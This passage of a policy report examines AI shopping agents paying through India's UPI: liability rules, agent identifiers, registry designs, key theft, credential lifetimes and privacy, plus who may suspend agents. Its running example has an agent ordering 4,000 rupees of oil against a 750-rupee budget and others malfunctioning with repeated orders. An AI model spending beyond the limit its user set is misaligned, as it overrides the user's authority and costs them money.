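| The agent orders 6,000 rupees of oil | Asha's bank, because of the limit per payment | The bank | Nobody |
| It orders 4,000 rupees of oil, over her weekly budget | The agent's maker, or the bank if it holds the budget as a rule | The shop and the maker | Asha, unless the shop takes the oil back or the maker pays |
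| It buys the wrong kind of rice | The shop, if it asks her to confirm | The shop and the maker | Asha, unless the shop accepts a return |
| A thief steals the agent's key and orders groceries | The bank, once someone has cancelled the key | Both banks and the shop | Probably a bank, if Asha reports it in time |

*When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the agent buys something cheaper than the family normally has. The agent is mistaken about what Asha wanted, so a better identity check wouldn't catch the error.

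Under UPI Circle, the account holder remains liable, as Dubey notes in *UPI on Internet of Things*. She expects disputes over whether an agent exceeded its authority and whether a payment matched what the user intended. Asha has some protection against fraud. A bank must prove that a customer is liable for an unauthorised payment, according to ELP's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026). Revised rules that RBI (2026) issued in June will cover more kinds of fraud from 1 January 2027. The version for payments banks, RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Payments Banks - Responsible Business Conduct) Second Amendment Directions* (2026), frees customers from liability for third-party breaches that they report within five days. It also provides compensation for fraud losses of up to 50,000 rupees.

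But Asha's own agent ordered the oil, so nobody defrauded her. She could argue that the payment was unauthorised because it exceeded her budget, and the shop could reply that it didn't know about her budget. The Reserve Bank was probably right to want to know how such disputes would be settled before it let millions of people use agents.

One fair answer would be to charge the loss to whoever failed to set, pass on or enforce the spending limit. If Asha had registered a budget of 750 rupees and her bank paid 4,000, the bank should refund her. If the agent's maker accepted her budget but never passed it on, the maker should pay. If she set no budget, she would normally have to keep the oil. Each of them would then have a reason to do their part correctly. If the agent bought the wrong bag of rice, Asha would still have to return it to the shop.

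Tracing the mistake would take several records. NPCI's records would show which agent paid which shop and how much, but only the shop's would show that the purchase was oil, and only the agent's maker could explain why the agent chose it. If all these records shared an order number, an adjudicator could combine them without anyone having to hold all the information in advance.

Asha may also find it hard to stop the next order. Unlike UPI's Autopay system for recurring bills, Reserve Pay doesn't require a warning before each debit, according to Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*. The shop or her app has to notify her only when the money moves. NPCI requires merchants to offer a clearly marked option to change or cancel the reserve, and its guideline shows customers removing it in their UPI app. But Pine Labs tells merchants that customers won't find that option in the UPI app and have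 to ask the merchant.

If Pine Labs is right about how the system works in practice, the company that profits from the reserve also controls how users cancel it. Asha can still unlink the agent in her UPI app, and she should be able to cancel the reserve there too. Problems with UPI Autopay give some reason to worry. In February 2026 the Reserve Bank asked NPCI to look into a rise in wrong deductions and in complaints about trouble cancelling, according to Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026).

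The reserve limits the damage because Asha can lose at most 10,000 rupees from it, and only to one grocer. A thief with the agent's key could have rice delivered to his own house, but he couldn't transfer her savings to his account.

### The research case for identifiers

Researchers argued for agent identifiers before payment companies began building them. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as one conversation with a chatbot, because two copies of the same model can have different instructions and users. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it.

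They give three main reasons. A user may want to check whether a system has a safety certificate. After an accident, an investigator needs to know whom to investigate. And if an agent malfunctions, for example by placing the same order every ten seconds, the shop needs to know whom to contact to shut it down. In a later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and different co-authors add that shared systems could help people report incidents and reverse an agent's actions. They compare such systems to the secure web connections that online shopping depends on.

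The accident case is the most convincing of these. A shop that has received 300 orders for oil can block the sender's internet address, but that address may belong to a cloud company that hosts thousands of other agents. If each agent had an identifier, the shop could block only the one that sent the orders.

The case for identifiers is weaker against criminals, who can run an agent without one or steal somebody else's. Identifiers stop criminals only if shops and banks refuse agents that don't have them, which means honest people have to get them too. The strictest system would therefore give the most protection, but it would also give issuers the most power. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where an agent could do a lot of harm, such as by moving money or contacting real people. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, and it would let an agent that only reads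 public web pages go without one.

These claims still rest mostly on argument. Nobody has yet compared shops that require agent identifiers with similar shops that don't, so we have no good estimate of how much fraud or error the identifiers prevent.

### One registry, several issuers or none

Somebody has to vouch for the agent's key, unless nobody does. The three main designs differ mostly in who that is.

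| | One national registry | Several accredited issuers that recognise one another | Keys that agents issue themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can exclude an agent | The registry's operator, from the whole network | One issuer, though the agent can apply to another; the accrediting body can remove an issuer | Each shop or bank, for itself only |
| Who can observe | The operator, if shops check with it on every order | Each issuer, for its own agents | No central body, though shops can compare notes |
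| What an outage stops | New agents, and every payment that needs a live check | The agents of one issuer | Usually one agent |
| What a stolen signing key allows | Fake versions of any agent | Fakes of one issuer's agents, or of anyone's if the rules are loose | Fakes of one agent |
| Main weakness | Everyone depends on one body | The least careful issuer sets the standard | A key shows nothing about who is behind it |

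NPCI's protocol belongs in the first column. The card networks also keep registries, but each runs its own, so a developer whom Visa rejects can still apply to Mastercard. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its request to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a key in Visa's directory. Mastercard registers agents and gives them a token that replaces the card number. 商傳媒 reports that both companies are working with Ant International, a Singapore-based payments firm, on a "Know Your Agent" framework that would make their checks compatible. That would move them towards the second design, with private companies controlling admission.

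Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025) defines signed records called mandates, one for what the user asked for and another for the exact basket the agent chose. It could work with any of the three designs. It would help settle the dispute over the oil, since an adjudicator could compare Asha's signed budget of 750 rupees with the agent's basket worth 4,000.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on standards but has not set up a registry. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked companies to comment on how to identify agents, limit their access and record what they do. The OpenID Foundation also wants common standards and warns that companies may otherwise build incompatible systems. Both approaches fit most easily with several issuers.

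Self-issued keys are the most open design, and they suit agents that search or negotiate. A developer can create one in less than a second without asking permission, but so can a fraudster, who could make a million in an evening. A shop can learn from a key only that it is dealing with the same agent as last time.

For payments, Asha could register a key the agent has generated itself with her bank, which already knows who she is. The bank would then accept the agent's signature up to a small limit, and nobody would have to approve the agent's maker. If she chose a bad agent and had reserved 10,000 rupees at one grocer, she would lose at most that amount.

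### When an issuer loses its key

Several issuers sound safer than one, but that depends on a detail in the rules. Suppose each issuer has a 1% chance per year that someone steals its signing key. With 20 independent issuers, the chance that at least one loses its key is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

With 20 issuers, a theft exposes about a twentieth of the network if each issuer can vouch only for its own agents. If any issuer can vouch for any agent, the same theft exposes the whole network, and this is 18 times as likely to happen as it would be with a single registry.

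The web has already had this problem with the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the real Gmail or bank website. Many companies can issue these certificates, and for a long time any of them could issue one for any website. In 2011 an intruder broke into a small Dutch issuer called DigiNotar and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to spy on around 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which disrupted Dutch government websites that used its certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

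Browser makers later required issuers to list their certificates in public logs, so that a company can spot a false one in its own name. Agent issuers could do the same. But a log doesn't prevent the theft, and a public list of every agent that works for Asha would create a privacy problem. It would be better to log the companies that make agents, but not their customers.

Short-lived credentials offer another defence. If a credential lasts an hour, a thief who steals an agent's key can use it for an hour at most after the issuer stops renewing it. The shop doesn't need to check a list of cancelled credentials, so the issuer doesn't learn where Asha shops either. The cost is a lot of renewals. For N agents whose credentials last T seconds, the issuers have to handle:

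renewals per second = N / T

The table assumes 100 million agents that renew at the last moment, spread evenly through the day.

| Credential lasts | Longest misuse after withdrawal | Renewals per second | Agents that a five-hour outage stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 333,000 | All |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 27,800 | All |
| 1 day | 1 day | 1,160 | 21% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 13 | 0.2% |

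Hourly renewal would require about three times as many messages as UPI handled payments in August 2026, when Seth put the average at 9,150 a second. Any long outage at the issuer would also stop every agent. Daily credentials are a better compromise for groceries. If agents renewed them 12 hours early, a five-hour outage would stop none of them, but there would be twice as many renewals. Short-lived credentials don't help if the thief has the issuer's signing key, because he can then renew any credential he likes.

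### What the shop learns about Asha

If an AI agent uses the same identifier everywhere, its owner can be tracked across services. Suppose Asha's agent shows the same credential to a grocer, a pharmacy and a divorce lawyer's booking page. Anyone who obtains all three records can link them. Today she might use a different email address with each business, which would make the records harder to link.

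Selective disclosure lets her show only part of a credential. The issuer takes each fact about her, such as her name, city or spending limit, adds a random number to it and scrambles the result with a one-way function. It then signs the list of scrambled values. To prove her limit, the agent shows the grocer the signed list, the limit and the random number that was added to it. The grocer scrambles the limit and its random number in the same way and checks that the result is on the list. It cannot work out her name or city from the other scrambled values.

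This hides Asha's name but not that the same credential was used in two places, because the signature and scrambled values are identical each time. To prevent this, the issuer can give her agent a batch of credentials to use once each. More advanced signatures let an agent prove it has a valid credential without showing the signature itself, but fewer systems support them.

Even perfect cryptography can't hide everything. The grocer needs an address to deliver the oil, and the bank needs to know whose account to debit. A pharmacy and a grocer that both deliver to Asha's flat can work out that they share a customer, whatever her agent shows them. These methods help most with digital services, such as a legal advice site that only needs to know that a real adult has authorised the agent.

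Privacy also makes agents harder to trace. If credentials can't be connected to people like Asha, nobody can find the owner of an agent that places 300 false orders. One compromise is to let the issuer keep a record of the connection and reveal it only when a court orders it. People would still have to trust the issuer, which is a reason to have more than one.

### Small developers

Registration also takes time and money, which matter more to a student than to Google. Only software that NPCI has approved can pay through UPI Circle, and Dubey notes that NPCI hasn't made clear what it will approve or which security standards it will apply. The sponsoring bank must also ensure that only "paid software profiles" can use the service. NPCI may think paying customers are easier to identify, but if it applies the rule literally, a free, open-source shopping agent could never qualify, however safe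 it was.

The bank also has reasons to prefer large companies. A security review costs about the same for an agent with 500 users as for one with five million, and the bank gets the blame if the agent misbehaves. So even if nobody intends to exclude anyone, the agents on offer could all come from a few big firms.

NPCI could match its checks to the money at risk. An agent that can spend 1,000 rupees a month might need only an automatic test and a named contact, while one that can spend 15,000 would need a full review. A fraudster could get around this by registering hundreds of low-limit agents, but would still have to persuade hundreds of customers to link them.

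### Who may cut an agent off

A registry's power to cancel dangerous agents within minutes could also be used against agents that are merely inconvenient. NPCI promotes its own payment app, so it might judge an agent that competes with that app. A government could ask for the removal of an assistant that gives answers it dislikes. If the agent's maker then lost access to every bank and shop in India at once, it might go out of business before it could win in court.

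There is also a good argument for cutting agents off quickly. If a bad update makes a popular agent order everything twice, two million customers could lose money before a committee has met. Dubey reports that under UPI Circle, delegation lapses after six months without use and can end immediately on a security concern, such as suspected tampering. The six-month lapse is harmless. The power to end delegation immediately is necessary, but "security concerns" is a broad phrase and doesn't limit how long a suspension lasts.

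Different kinds of withdrawal need different rules. Asha should be able to dismiss her agent at any time without giving a reason. Her bank should be able to stop that agent if the payments look wrong, but it should tell her straight away. Removing a company's agents for all their customers is far more serious. The registry could be allowed to suspend a company for, say, 72 hours in an emergency. After that, it would have to give written reasons, and an independent body would have to agree to any extension.

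Having several issuers would make such a veto harder to use, because a company dropped by one could go to another, but it wouldn't remove the veto. If all the issuers need accreditation from the same regulator, the regulator can tell them all to drop the company. In UPI, every payment also still goes through NPCI's switch. Nobody can cancel a self-issued key, but NPCI can refuse to carry a payment that the agent has signed with it.

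Even a justified suspension can hurt customers. If NPCI cut off Asha's agent in the third week, about 6,000 rupees might still be in the reserve with the grocer. She could spend it there herself, but if she wanted to spend it elsewhere and the grocer was slow to release it, she might have to wait until the 90 days ended. A rule that ends the reserve when the agent loses its registration, unless she chooses to keep it, would return her money the same day.
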